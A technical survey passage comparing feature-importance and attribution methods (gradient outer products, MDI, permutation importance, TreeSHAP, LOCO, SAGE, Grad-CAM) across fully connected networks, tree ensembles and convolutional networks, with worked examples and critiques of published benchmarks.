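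so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. Tansley and colleagues prove that the exponent for a linear network with L layers is 1/L, which means that 1/2 can't be right at every depth. For a map, the exponent mainly affects contrast. If G is diagonal, a pixel that scores four times as high as another in G scores only twice as high in its square root.

For ReLU networks, the relation can fail for every exponent. Tansley and colleagues use the example ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with data spread equally over the four combinations of signs. W₁ᵀW₁ has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and no power of G removes the off-diagonal entries. But within each matrix the diagonal entries are equal, indicating that the two features matter equally, so an importance map would not show this particular failure.

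### Older measures based on weights

People tried to read importance from a network's weights long before this. Garson's measure, from 1991, applies to networks with one hidden layer. It divides each hidden unit's output weight among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their weights to that unit, then adds up each input's shares. Olden's measure, from the early 2000s, keeps the signs of the weights. It multiplies the two weights on each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. In a ReLU network, this sum equals the gradient when every hidden unit is active.

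In the network for |x₁|, the two products are 1 and −1, so Olden's measure gives x₁ a score of zero. Garson's measure correctly gives x₁ all the importance, but it fails when hidden units cancel. If two identical hidden units have output weights of 1 and −1, the output is always zero and so is G, but Garson's measure and W₁ᵀW₁ still assign importance to the units' inputs. The weights alone therefore don't determine what the network responds to, and if W₁ᵀW₁ matches G in a trained network, training must have caused the match.

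### How gradient descent produces the match

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, start by writing

G = W₁ᵀKW₁

where K is the average of *vv*ᵀ over the data. The two matrices share W₁, so some similarity is built in. The rest depends on whether K emphasises the same combinations of hidden units as the weights do.

They tested this on a task in which only five of the inputs matter:

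y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁

With normally distributed inputs, each of the five has an average derivative of zero and a mean squared derivative of 2. After training, the five inputs stood out in both G and W₁ᵀW₁, and the correlation between the two matrices was 0.93. Beaglehole and colleagues then replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The correlation fell to 0.53, and the pattern of five inputs became harder to see. Sharing W₁ is therefore not enough to explain the match.

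The simplest example of gradient descent aligning W₁ᵀW₁ with G has one training image *x* and first-layer weights that start at zero. The first update makes W₁ a multiple of *vx*ᵀ, so W₁ᵀW₁ is a multiple of *xx*ᵀ. If *v* has barely changed, the gradient W₁ᵀ*v* is then a multiple of *x*, so G is also a multiple of *xx*ᵀ.

With many images, the early changes to W₁ᵀW₁ and G are both weighted sums of products of training images. The weights depend on the errors and on 𝒦 for W₁ᵀW₁ or 𝒦² for G, where 𝒦 is the matrix of inner products of the signals *v* for each pair of images. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two sums are often similar. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the sums become perfectly correlated at the start of training for very wide networks and data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, under some further assumptions.

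The extra factor of 𝒦 also makes it possible to break the match. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a dataset whose labels make the additional term in G as unlike W₁ᵀW₁ as possible. As they strengthened this effect, the correlation between the early changes to the two matrices fell, in close agreement with their calculations. The experiment used a network with squared activations instead of ReLU and measured only the start of training, so it doesn't show that the match would also be missing at the end.

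A more ordinary cause of a mismatch between W₁ᵀW₁ and G is large initial weights, which training needs to change only slightly. In the five-input task, W₁ᵀW₁ stayed close to its random starting form, while G showed the relevant inputs only faintly. Forcing the first layer to make large updates restored the match.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different formula for W₁ᵀW₁, which holds exactly once training with weight decay has converged. For one pixel, it says that

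sum of squared first-layer weights = −(1/λ) × average of (xⱼ × ∂loss/∂xⱼ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The right-hand side is an average of gradient times input, computed for the loss instead of a logit. It is zero for a pixel that is always black, in agreement with the earlier finding that weight decay gradually removes the weights of unused pixels. In deep fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the weights better than G did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which G was nearly uncorrelated with the weights.

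### What the average shows about use

G measures average sensitivity, so it shows which pixels the network has learned to respond to across the dataset but not which ones determined a particular prediction.

There is some good evidence that it works for the first purpose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonals of both matrices unexpectedly marked the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they instead replaced the eye pixels marked by G, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network probably relied on the eyes because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

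Unlike remove-and-retrain, this test alters the images but not the network, so it gives direct evidence of what that network uses. However, the two replaced regions may have differed in size, and a random region as large as the eye mask would have made a better comparison. Even a perfect result would not explain the network's output for a single photograph. If a woman in lipstick wears sunglasses, the averaged map still marks her eyes, though the network must have used something else.

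The maps also revealed a planted shortcut. In 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, a small star in the corner was gold for trucks and black for planes, and both matrices showed that the network relied on the star alone. In a similar experiment with 553 photographs, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images while its test accuracy was still about 80%. As training continued, the star appeared in W₁ᵀW₁ and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

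In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the top 2% of pixel values in the face photographs, 553 out of 27,648, and trained new networks on what remained. Accuracy improved in many settings. They used the same mask for every photograph, so its outline could not reveal the label, as it can when each image has its own mask. These results show that the selected pixels were informative, but not that the original network ignored the others.

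Feature leakage is an error in a map of one image, but the same marks are correct in a map averaged over the whole dataset. In the ten-coordinate example, the leaky network *f* and the network *g* both have equal diagonal scores for the first five coordinates and zero for the rest. They differ only in the off-diagonal entries, which are large for *f* and zero for *g*.

However, a suppressor variable still gets a nonzero score. In the earlier model x₁ − x₂, both features get 1 on the diagonal. Squaring the gradients also magnifies the effect of units, so the change of units that made the suppressor's gradient ten times that of x₁ makes its score 100 times that of x₁.

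The average may describe the task as much as the particular network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used G to improve a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. They trained the machine, computed its G, used that matrix to give influential features more weight when measuring similarity, and repeated the process. On 12 face tasks, the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of W₁ᵀW₁ in a fully connected network. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) notes that a trained model's G comes to resemble the true function's G with surprisingly few examples. A description of the task helps someone studying faces, but someone auditing one network needs to know where it differs from other models that do the same task.

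### Filtering single predictions through the average

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tries to bring the clarity of the average back to individual predictions. The method is for tables and has three steps:

1. Compute G from the gradients of the predicted class's score on the training data.
2. Keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest, and rebuild the matrix from them. Call the result M.
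3. For the prediction being explained, multiply the gradient by M, and then multiply each feature's entry by the difference between its value and its training average.

The final scores are absolute values, scaled to add up to 1. The method is gradient times input with a filter that favours the directions in which the network is usually sensitive.

Katakam tested it with a fully connected network with four hidden layers on three artificial tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class score was a weighted sum of the same five features. The sparse task also used five features, in scores such as sin(x₁) + x₂². The interaction task used six, in scores such as x₁x₂ + x₃. The other features were noise. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the features agreed with the right answer, and what share of its total score fell on noise features. A method that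 scored every feature equally would put 75% of its total on noise features in the first two tasks and 70% in the third.

| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: share on noise | Sparse: rank correlation | Sparse: share on noise | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: share on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 6.6% | 0.516 | 24.4% | 0.534 | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 16.0% | 0.511 | 40.9% | 0.466 | 49.6% |
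| LIME | 0.696 | 17.2% | 0.358 | 61.9% | 0.230 | 62.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 24.5% | 0.403 | 45.3% | 0.432 | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 29.9% | 0.400 | 46.1% | 0.431 | 53.6% |

AGOP-IxG scored highest on both measures in every task, though only narrowly ahead of SHAP in rank correlation on the sparse task. On a third measure, the share of the truly important features among a method's top choices, LIME did best on the linear task and SHAP led by 0.001 on the sparse task. AGOP-IxG was at least 350 times faster than SHAP.

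But the "right answer" came from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so it must have memorised some of those errors, possibly using the noise features. A faithful map might therefore have to give the noise features some weight, which would lower its benchmark score. Katakam makes this point about wrong predictions and excludes them, but it applies to correct ones too.

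The benchmark's right answer was also gradient times input for the true formula, which puts integrated gradients and SHAP at a disadvantage. For x₁x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 0.8), gradient times input gives (1, 1, 0.8), so x₃ ranks last. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), so x₃ ranks first. The benchmark would mark the second ranking as wrong even if the network had learned the formula perfectly. This advantage for gradient times input can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's lead, since ordinary gradient times input shares it and did worse than SHAP. The filter does seem to remove noise.

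It can also remove the explanation for an unusual input. Suppose a network responds only to x₁ for 199 inputs out of 200 and only to x₂ for the other one, with a derivative of 1 in each case. G then has 0.995 and 0.005 on its diagonal. The second value is below 1% of the first, so the filter discards it, and every score for the one unusual input is zero. Unusual predictions, such as a loan refused for a rare reason, are often the ones that most need explaining.

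The results on real data were inconclusive. Katakam used remove-and-retrain on census records, where the task is to predict income, and on records of credit card defaults. The test requires a single ranking of the features, so Katakam averaged each method's scores over the training set. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 across methods on the census data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on the census data and third on the credit data.

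Katakam's explanation is that the method is designed for individual predictions, while the test needs a global ranking. Removing the top 5–10% of the census features even raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, probably because other columns carried the same information. The comparison had no random ranking, so it can't show whether any method beat chance. It also left out the diagonal of G, which would have given a global ranking directly.

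## Comparison with importance measures for tree ensembles

Many analysts would use a tree ensemble instead of a network for census or credit records like those in Katakam's tests. A tree has no useful gradient, so the ensemble's importance scores measure something different from a network's gradients. The scores are often tidier than the gradients, but this alone doesn't show that forests are easier to explain.

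Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, write a decision tree as

f(x) = Σₘ cₘ × 1(x ∈ Rₘ)

Each leaf (an end point with no further tests) covers a region Rₘ of the input space and predicts a constant cₘ. The term 1(x ∈ Rₘ) is 1 if the input lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Since each split compares one feature with a threshold, the regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A ReLU network also divides the input space into regions, but in each region it applies a weight vector to the input instead of predicting a constant.

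Averaging many trees only divides the input space into smaller boxes of constant output, so a forest's gradient, like a single tree's, is zero wherever it is defined. Integrated gradients also gives every feature a score of zero, even if the prediction differs between the baseline and the input, because the output changes only in jumps and the integral of the derivative misses them.

### Mean decrease in impurity

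One common measure for trees uses numbers that the program computes anyway while building them. At each node, the program tries splits on the available features and keeps the one that most reduces impurity, the spread of target values among the training examples at that node. For numerical targets, impurity is usually the sum of squared deviations from the node's average, written Q below. The mean decrease in impurity (MDI) of a feature adds up the reductions from all its splits. In the definition that Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) give in *Local MDI+*, with *n* training examples, this is

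MDIₖ = (1/n) × Σ (Q(node) − Q(left) − Q(right)), summed over the splits on feature *k*

A forest's score is the average over its trees.

Suppose four training examples have targets 0, 0, 4 and 6. A split on x₁ separates the two zeros from the rest, which lowers Q from 27 to 2. A split on x₂ then separates the 4 from the 6 and lowers Q to 0. The MDI is 25/4 = 6.25 for x₁ and 2/4 = 0.5 for x₂. The scores add up to 6.75, the variance of the targets, because the tree fits all four targets exactly.

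Of the three meanings of "use", MDI comes closest to association, but it measures association among the training examples that reach a particular node. A suppressor can therefore score above zero. Suppose x₁ = *s* + *d*, x₂ = *d* and the target is *s*. Splitting on x₂ at the top of the tree does not reduce impurity. But once a split on x₁ has grouped examples with similar values of *s* + *d*, a smaller *d* goes with a larger *s*, so splitting on x₂ reduces impurity.

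MDI's best-known fault is that it scores features on the same examples used to build the tree. Liang and colleagues restate a 2023 result that a feature's MDI is proportional to the share of variance explained, on those examples, by a regression on that feature's splits. If the target is pure noise and the tree grows until every leaf holds one example, the splits fit the noise perfectly, and the MDI scores add up to the target's entire variance.

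MDI is also biased towards features with many values. A yes-or-no column allows only one split, while a column with 1,000 distinct values allows 999, which gives the tree far more chances to fit noise. When several features carry the same information, a tree tends to split early on one of them, which inflates that feature's score and leaves little for the others.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance judges a feature by how much worse the predictions become without its correct values:

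1. Measure the model's average error on data it did not train on.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each row gets another row's value for that feature.
3. Measure the error again with the same model, and take the increase as the feature's score.

In a random forest, each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement. This leaves out about a third of the examples, which can serve as test data for computing permutation importance. But the procedure needs only predictions, so it also works for a neural network.

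The score is a relative of contribution, with values from other rows as the baseline. It differs in averaging over the whole dataset and in counting a change in the output only if it affects the error. For a linear model with squared error, a feature with weight *w* has an expected score of

2w² × Var(x)

provided the model's errors are uncorrelated with the feature. This is the mean squared gradient, the diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product, times twice the feature's variance. The variance removes the dependence on units that troubled the squared gradient, since recording a feature in units ten times as large multiplies *w* by 10 but divides the variance by 100. A suppressor still gets a positive score.

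Correlated features are a more serious problem for permutation importance. Shuffling the ages in a set of medical records might produce a four-year-old with two pregnancies, and training does not determine what a model predicts for such a patient. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, have to make the strong assumption that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring before they can prove anything about permutation importance. Without this assumption, a model that is accurate on all real data can still make arbitrary predictions on shuffled data.

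Shuffling a feature can create unrealistic inputs, which can distort a comparison between a network and a forest. A regression forest predicts averages of training targets, so its output stays within their range for any input. A ReLU network extrapolates linearly outside the data, so its output can go far beyond that range. The same shuffle may therefore increase the network's error much more, even if the two models agree on every real patient. One remedy is conditional feature importance, which draws the new value from those that are plausible given the row's other features.

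### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, explains single predictions using a fast way to compute Shapley values for trees. In its original form, it handles a missing feature by following both branches of any split on that feature and weighting them by the number of training examples that went each way.

For one input, the same small tree predicts 6. The weighted prediction is 2.5 with no features known, 5 with only x₁ known, and 3 with only x₂ known. Adding x₁ first raises the prediction by 2.5, and adding it second raises it by 3, so its score is the average, 2.75. For x₂, the increases are 0.5 and 1, so its score is 0.75. The scores add up to 3.5, the difference between 6 and 2.5.

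TreeSHAP therefore measures contribution, with an average over the training data as the baseline, and it satisfies completeness. It still depends on an assumption about missing features. In this example, if x₁ is missing, the method weights the two branches of the x₁ split equally, even if the value of x₂ makes one of them far more likely. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional ways of filling in missing features agree only when the features are independent.

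### Why a forest's map of the digits looks clean

Arranged as a square image, a forest's MDI scores for the 784 MNIST pixels should form a smooth blob in the middle with completely black corners. A network's gradient for a single image of a 7 looks noisy by comparison. Much of this difference is unrelated to how the two models classify digits.

A pixel that never varies scores exactly zero in a forest, while a network's gradient there reflects untrained weights. Permutation importance would give that pixel zero in the network too, because shuffling identical values changes nothing. The earlier border pixel, which is white in only six of 60,000 images, would also score close to zero, since shuffling it alters at most 12 images and hardly affects the average error. If both maps used permutation importance, the network's map would therefore have the same clean corners as the forest's.

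The smoothness in the middle comes largely from averaging. MDI combines all the training images and, typically, hundreds of trees. At each split, a forest considers only a random selection of features, often the square root of the total, or 28 of the 784 pixels for MNIST. The best pixel is usually not among them, so different splits use different neighbours in its place, and these neighbours end up with similar scores. A single tree's map would probably be a scatter of isolated dots, because there is no averaging over trees.

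The forest's importance map and the network's gradient for one image differ in the model, the measure and the number of images used. A fairer comparison would use permutation importance for both models, or Shapley values from both for the same image of a 7 with the same baseline.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, trains a second model without the feature and compares the errors:

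LOCOⱼ = error of the model trained without feature *j* − error of the model trained with all features

LOCO removes the same column from every row, whereas remove-and-retrain erases different pixels in each image. LOCO measures how much information about the target a feature adds to the others, which is a form of association and not a property of one trained model. In the suppressor example, if *s* and *d* are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the two features together predict the target exactly. The lowest possible squared error is 1 without x₁ and 0.5 without x₂. The suppressor, x₂, therefore scores 0.5, even though it has no association with the target on its own.

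SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, adds the features in every possible order and credits each with the average reduction in error. For each set of features, it averages the model's predictions over the missing ones instead of retraining the model. Its marginal and conditional versions fill in missing values as interventional and conditional Shapley values do, respectively. The conditional version usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

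### One feature recorded twice

Suppose the target equals x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. In a single tree, any split on x₁ would work equally well on x₂, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides which feature is used and credited with importance. If the rule always picks the first column, x₁ gets all the importance and x₂ gets none.

A forest that may consider only one randomly chosen feature at each split gives the copies about equal importance when averaged over hundreds of trees. Any one tree still strongly favours one copy, because the first split alone removes three quarters of the variance if the values are spread evenly over an interval.

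In a linear network, as with the two identical pixels earlier, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Equal starting weights lead to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with equal gradients. Other starting weights lead to other pairs that add up to 1, such as 3 and −2. The table compares three of these models, with errors in units of the target's variance. Each pair gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

| Measure | Model x₁ | Model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | Model 3x₁ − 2x₂ |
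|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −2) |
| Permutation importance | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (18, 8) |
| LOCO | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| SAGE, marginal | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −2) |
| SAGE, conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The three models make the same predictions for every input that can occur. In the averaging model, shuffling x₁ affects only half of the prediction. Because the error is squared, the score is a quarter as large, 0.5 instead of 2. In the third model, shuffling x₁ raises the error by 18, although always guessing the average would give an error of only 1. Shuffling produces rows where x₁ no longer equals x₂, and this model's predictions change far more on those rows than the other models' predictions do.

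LOCO is zero throughout because the remaining copy supplies everything the dropped one did. Discarding both columns on that evidence would lose all the information. Treating the copies as a group avoids this mistake. In all three models, dropping both raises the error by 1, and shuffling both in the same order raises it by 2.

All of these rows are correct. If the sensor that records x₁ breaks, permutation importance shows that the first model's error will rise much more than the second's. If the aim is to stop paying for a sensor, LOCO correctly shows that either one can be removed, though not both. LOCO is less useful for digits because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. Removing a single pixel would barely affect accuracy, so a LOCO map of MNIST would take 784 rounds of retraining and be nearly blank.

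### A correction that refits the model

Correlated features also distort explanations of a forest's individual predictions. Liang and colleagues tested this on 250 examples with 100 features. The first 50 were correlated with one another, and the target depended on six of those 50. When the correlation was very strong, TreeSHAP, LIME and a local version of MDI ranked the independent noise features above the six real ones, because the credit for each real feature was spread across its many near-copies.

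Their own method, Local MDI+, ranked the six highest at every level of correlation. It builds on the fact that an ordinary linear regression can reproduce a tree's predictions. The regression predicts the target from one column per split, which has one value for examples that go left, another for those that go right, and zero for those that never reach the split. Local MDI+ changes this regression by including the examples left out of the tree's training sample, adding the original features as extra columns, and penalising large coefficients. To score a feature for one input, it multiplies the value in each of the feature's columns by that column's coefficient and adds the results.

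On 12 real datasets, Liang and colleagues kept the top 10% of features for each training example, replaced the others with their averages, and retrained a forest. Local MDI+ had the best average rank of the four methods (1.25), followed by LIME (2.17), TreeSHAP (2.83) and Local MDI (3.75).

These results show that the scores are good at finding informative features, but they are weaker evidence that the scores explain the forest. The regression is fitted to the actual targets, not to the forest's predictions, so its coefficients describe a new model built from the forest's splits. Gjølbye and colleagues avoided the true labels in PatternLocal for this reason. If the original forest did spread its splits over 50 correlated features, then giving each a small score describes the forest accurately.

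### Networks and forests on the same tasks

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) compared neural networks and tree ensembles on artificial tasks with known relevant features. In the ring task, the label depends on whether a point given by two features lies on a ring. In the XOR task, it depends on whether two features lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Two further tasks combined these rules, and one of them also used the sum of two more features. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and Passemiers and colleagues added irrelevant features until there were 2,048 features in total.

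The study compared a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 16 units to a forest of 500 trees. A feature's global score for the network was the average absolute value of its local scores. For tasks with two relevant features, the table gives the share of those two that ranked in the top two places, and likewise for tasks with four or six. These shares are averaged over all the dataset sizes. The last row gives the share expected from a random ranking, which is well above zero because the smallest datasets contained only relevant features.

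| Model and measure | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, gradient | 25.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 56.1% |
| Network, permutation | 25.8% | 53.0% | 32.9% | 55.6% |
| Network, Shapley values | 23.5% | 52.3% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| Forest, TreeSHAP | 100.0% | 40.2% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| Forest, MDI | 100.0% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |

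Passemiers and colleagues conclude that methods for interpreting networks are still far from reliable. Their own numbers point more to the network than to the methods. Replacing the gradient with permutation importance or Shapley values hardly changes the network's results, while moving from the network to the forest changes them a great deal, even with Shapley values for both. (The baselines are also similar. The network's inputs ran from −1 to 1, so its zero baseline was the average input.)

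On the ring task, the network's predictions were close to chance with more than 32 features. A network that hasn't found the ring isn't using the right two features, so a faithful measure shouldn't attribute its predictions to them. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that feature selection depends on the quality of the model, but a benchmark that scores every method against the data can't show whether a low score comes from a bad explanation or from a good explanation of a bad model.

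The forest's advantage also depends on the task. Each ring feature alone carries some information about the label, and a simple statistic computed one feature at a time identified both features in every dataset. In the XOR task, neither feature is informative alone. Splitting on one of them leaves the class proportions unchanged, so the usual algorithm, which picks the best immediate split, has trouble finding the three splits that would solve the task. TreeSHAP on the forest did worse there than Shapley values on the network.

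### Averaging the models or the scores

Paillard and colleagues applied LOCO, SAGE and permutation importance to fully connected networks and forests. They asked how to handle models that predict equally well but rank the features differently. One can compute feature importance for each model and average the results, or average the models' predictions and compute feature importance for the combined model.

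Their three artificial tasks had 20 features, of which only some mattered, and as much noise as signal. The networks had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units. For LOCO and SAGE, scoring the combined model gave more accurate importance estimates for networks and forests alike. The reason is that LOCO subtracts one model's error from another's, so each model's own shortcomings end up in the score. Averaging the scores leaves those shortcomings in place, while averaging the predictions cancels some of them. For *B* models whose predictions have correlation ρ, Paillard and colleagues derive that combining the models multiplies the error in a LOCO score by about

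ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The derivation omits the models' bias (their average error over many training runs), which is valid only if the models with and without the feature are equally biased. The experiments don't rely on this step.

The choice made little difference to permutation importance, because the same model makes both the original and the shuffled predictions and much of its error cancels. It can't affect integrated gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

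Combining models that differed only in their random choices during training helped networks more than forests. Paillard and colleagues attribute this to networks being more sensitive to their starting weights than forests are to the random selection of features at each split. An importance ranking from one network therefore deserves less trust than one from a single forest, even when both use the same measure.

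The target in all these experiments was the importance a feature would have for the best possible model, approximated with 100,000 examples. That target suits a biologist who wants to know which proteins are associated with obesity, one of the applications studied, but not an auditor of one particular network.

### Uninformative columns and rotated data

Networks may also do worse at feature ranking because useless features affect them more than they affect tree ensembles. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree ensembles with four kinds of neural network on 45 tables, using at most 10,000 training examples in the main tests. The tree ensembles did better no matter how long the hyperparameter search ran.

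To find out why tree ensembles outperformed fully connected networks on tabular data, Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the columns that a random forest ranked lowest. A gradient-boosted model lost little accuracy even with half the columns removed, which means many of them were uninformative. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between the networks and the tree ensembles, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

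Grinsztajn and colleagues connect this to the rotation symmetry of fully connected networks. If the label depends on whether x₁ is positive, a tree needs one split. If the data are rotated by 45 degrees, the boundary becomes a diagonal, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of small splits, whereas a network just learns rotated weights. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their tables at random, the networks outperformed the trees, reversing the original order. The symmetry is a disadvantage on ordinary tables, where a column such as age or weight has its own meaning, because the network has to learn from the data which directions are the columns before it can ignore the useless ones. Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed by any method with this symmetry grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

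Later experiments support the finding. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced a transformer for small tables, reports that random rotations removed most of a gradient-boosted model's accuracy but did not affect a fully connected network, while uninformative columns hurt the network but not the boosted trees. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applied the same argument to particle physics, where a network performed worse when the data included noise features but still did better than chance. Not every neural network seems to have this weakness. Paillard and colleagues also tested TabICL, a network pretrained on many tables, on their three tasks, and its LOCO scores separated the relevant from the irrelevant features almost perfectly with 512 examples.

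A fully connected network trained on a fairly small tabular dataset therefore probably still depends somewhat on columns that carry no information. Shuffling a suspect column in new data is a quick check. If the predictions change but the error does not rise, the network depends on the column even though it does not improve the predictions.

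## Comparison with convolutional networks

A fully connected network has to learn from the data which inputs, such as table columns or image pixels, belong together. A convolutional network has some of this structure built in, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its importance maps often look more like the object in the picture, but this alone doesn't show that convolutional networks are easier to explain. Some of the best-looking maps come from a method that fully connected networks can't use, and some tasks suit one kind of network better than the other.

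### What shared weights change in the gradient

Take a filter with three weights, k₁, k₂ and k₃, that slides along a single row of pixels. The unit at position *p* computes

ReLU(k₁xₚ₋₁ + k₂xₚ + k₃xₚ₊₁ + b)

Each pixel therefore feeds only three units, through a different weight each time. Let vₚ be the derivative of the logit with respect to the sum in unit *p*, which is zero if the unit is inactive. The pixel's gradient is then

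∂f/∂xₚ = k₃vₚ₋₁ + k₂vₚ + k₁vₚ₊₁

A layer with several filters adds up one such expression per filter, and a 3 by 3 filter on an image has nine terms instead of three.

During training, every position contributes to the same three weights. For one image, gradient descent changes k₂ by

−(learning rate) × Σₚ (error signal at position p) × xₚ

All pixels share the weight k₂, including black corner pixels, so a stroke anywhere in the image changes it during training. The first layer therefore has no counterpart to the separate random weights that put dots in the far corners of a fully connected network's digit maps. If *b* is negative, the units over a black corner are also inactive, so the corner pixels score exactly zero.

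Later layers can still keep part of their random initialization. If *b* is positive, every unit over a black corner outputs *b* for every image. A fully connected layer directly after the filter has a separate weight for each of these units. Training changes all of those weights by the same amount, so the differences between them keep their random starting values. ResNets avoid this by averaging each filter's outputs over the whole image before the last layer.

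Weight sharing also links the gradients of neighbouring pixels. If vₚ is the same across a region, every pixel inside it gets the same score, v(k₁ + k₂ + k₃). But linked gradients need not be similar. If the values of vₚ are unrelated random numbers of equal variance, the filter (1, 2, 1) gives neighbouring pixels a correlation of 0.67, while (1, −2, 1) gives −0.67, which produces alternating light and dark dots.

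An outline in a convolutional network's map can come from the architecture alone, without training. Adebayo and colleagues found that several attribution methods acted like edge detectors when applied to a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, even when the filter was random. For the plain gradient, this happens because the units are either all active or all inactive where the brightness is uniform, so the gradient is constant there. It varies only near edges, where some units are active and others are not.

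### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Each filter *k* gives a grid of activations Aᵏ, which measures 14 by 14 in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier.
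2. Compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to every activation on every grid.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z positions of each grid, to get one weight per filter: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the grids with these weights and replace negative results with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The ReLU in step 4 keeps only evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes marked other objects too.

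Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input, applied to the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The two match exactly in a network that averages each grid of activations and then applies one linear layer, because the derivative is the same at every position of a grid. Before the ReLU, the entries of such a network's map add up to the logit minus its bias, so Grad-CAM measures contribution relative to a baseline where all these activations are zero.

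If fully connected layers follow the last grid, as in VGG-16, averaging the derivatives can hide a filter's contribution. Suppose a filter has activations (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions and derivatives (2, −2, 2, −2). Multiplying each activation by its derivative and adding the results gives 4. But the average derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the filter zero weight.

The map also shows location only approximately. In VGG-16, when the 14 by 14 map is enlarged to the size of a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its value can depend on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels.

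When only VGG-16's top prediction counted, boxes drawn around the brightest part of the Grad-CAM map missed the object or had the wrong label in 56.5% of images. The error rate was 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, used with colour segmentation. To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map. In their picture of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, so the information about the class came from the Grad-CAM map, while guided backpropagation added details such as stripes and ears.

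Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because fully connected layers lose spatial information. In a hidden layer of 1,024 units that each depend on all 784 pixels, each unit would count as a filter with a one-cell grid. Grad-CAM would then return a single number, which becomes a uniform grey square when enlarged. The only layer of a fully connected digit classifier with a spatial layout is the input. Grad-CAM applied to the input multiplies the whole image by the average gradient across its pixels. If black is coded as zero, the map is a copy of the digit when that average is positive and blank when it is negative.

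### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Convolutional networks shrink the image between layers, and this adds patterns to the gradient that a fully connected network can't have. One way to shrink the image is to move the filter two pixels at a time, a stride of 2. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of 2, the filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for one pixel in every 2 by 2 block and 1 for the other three. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights and have a gradient of 2.

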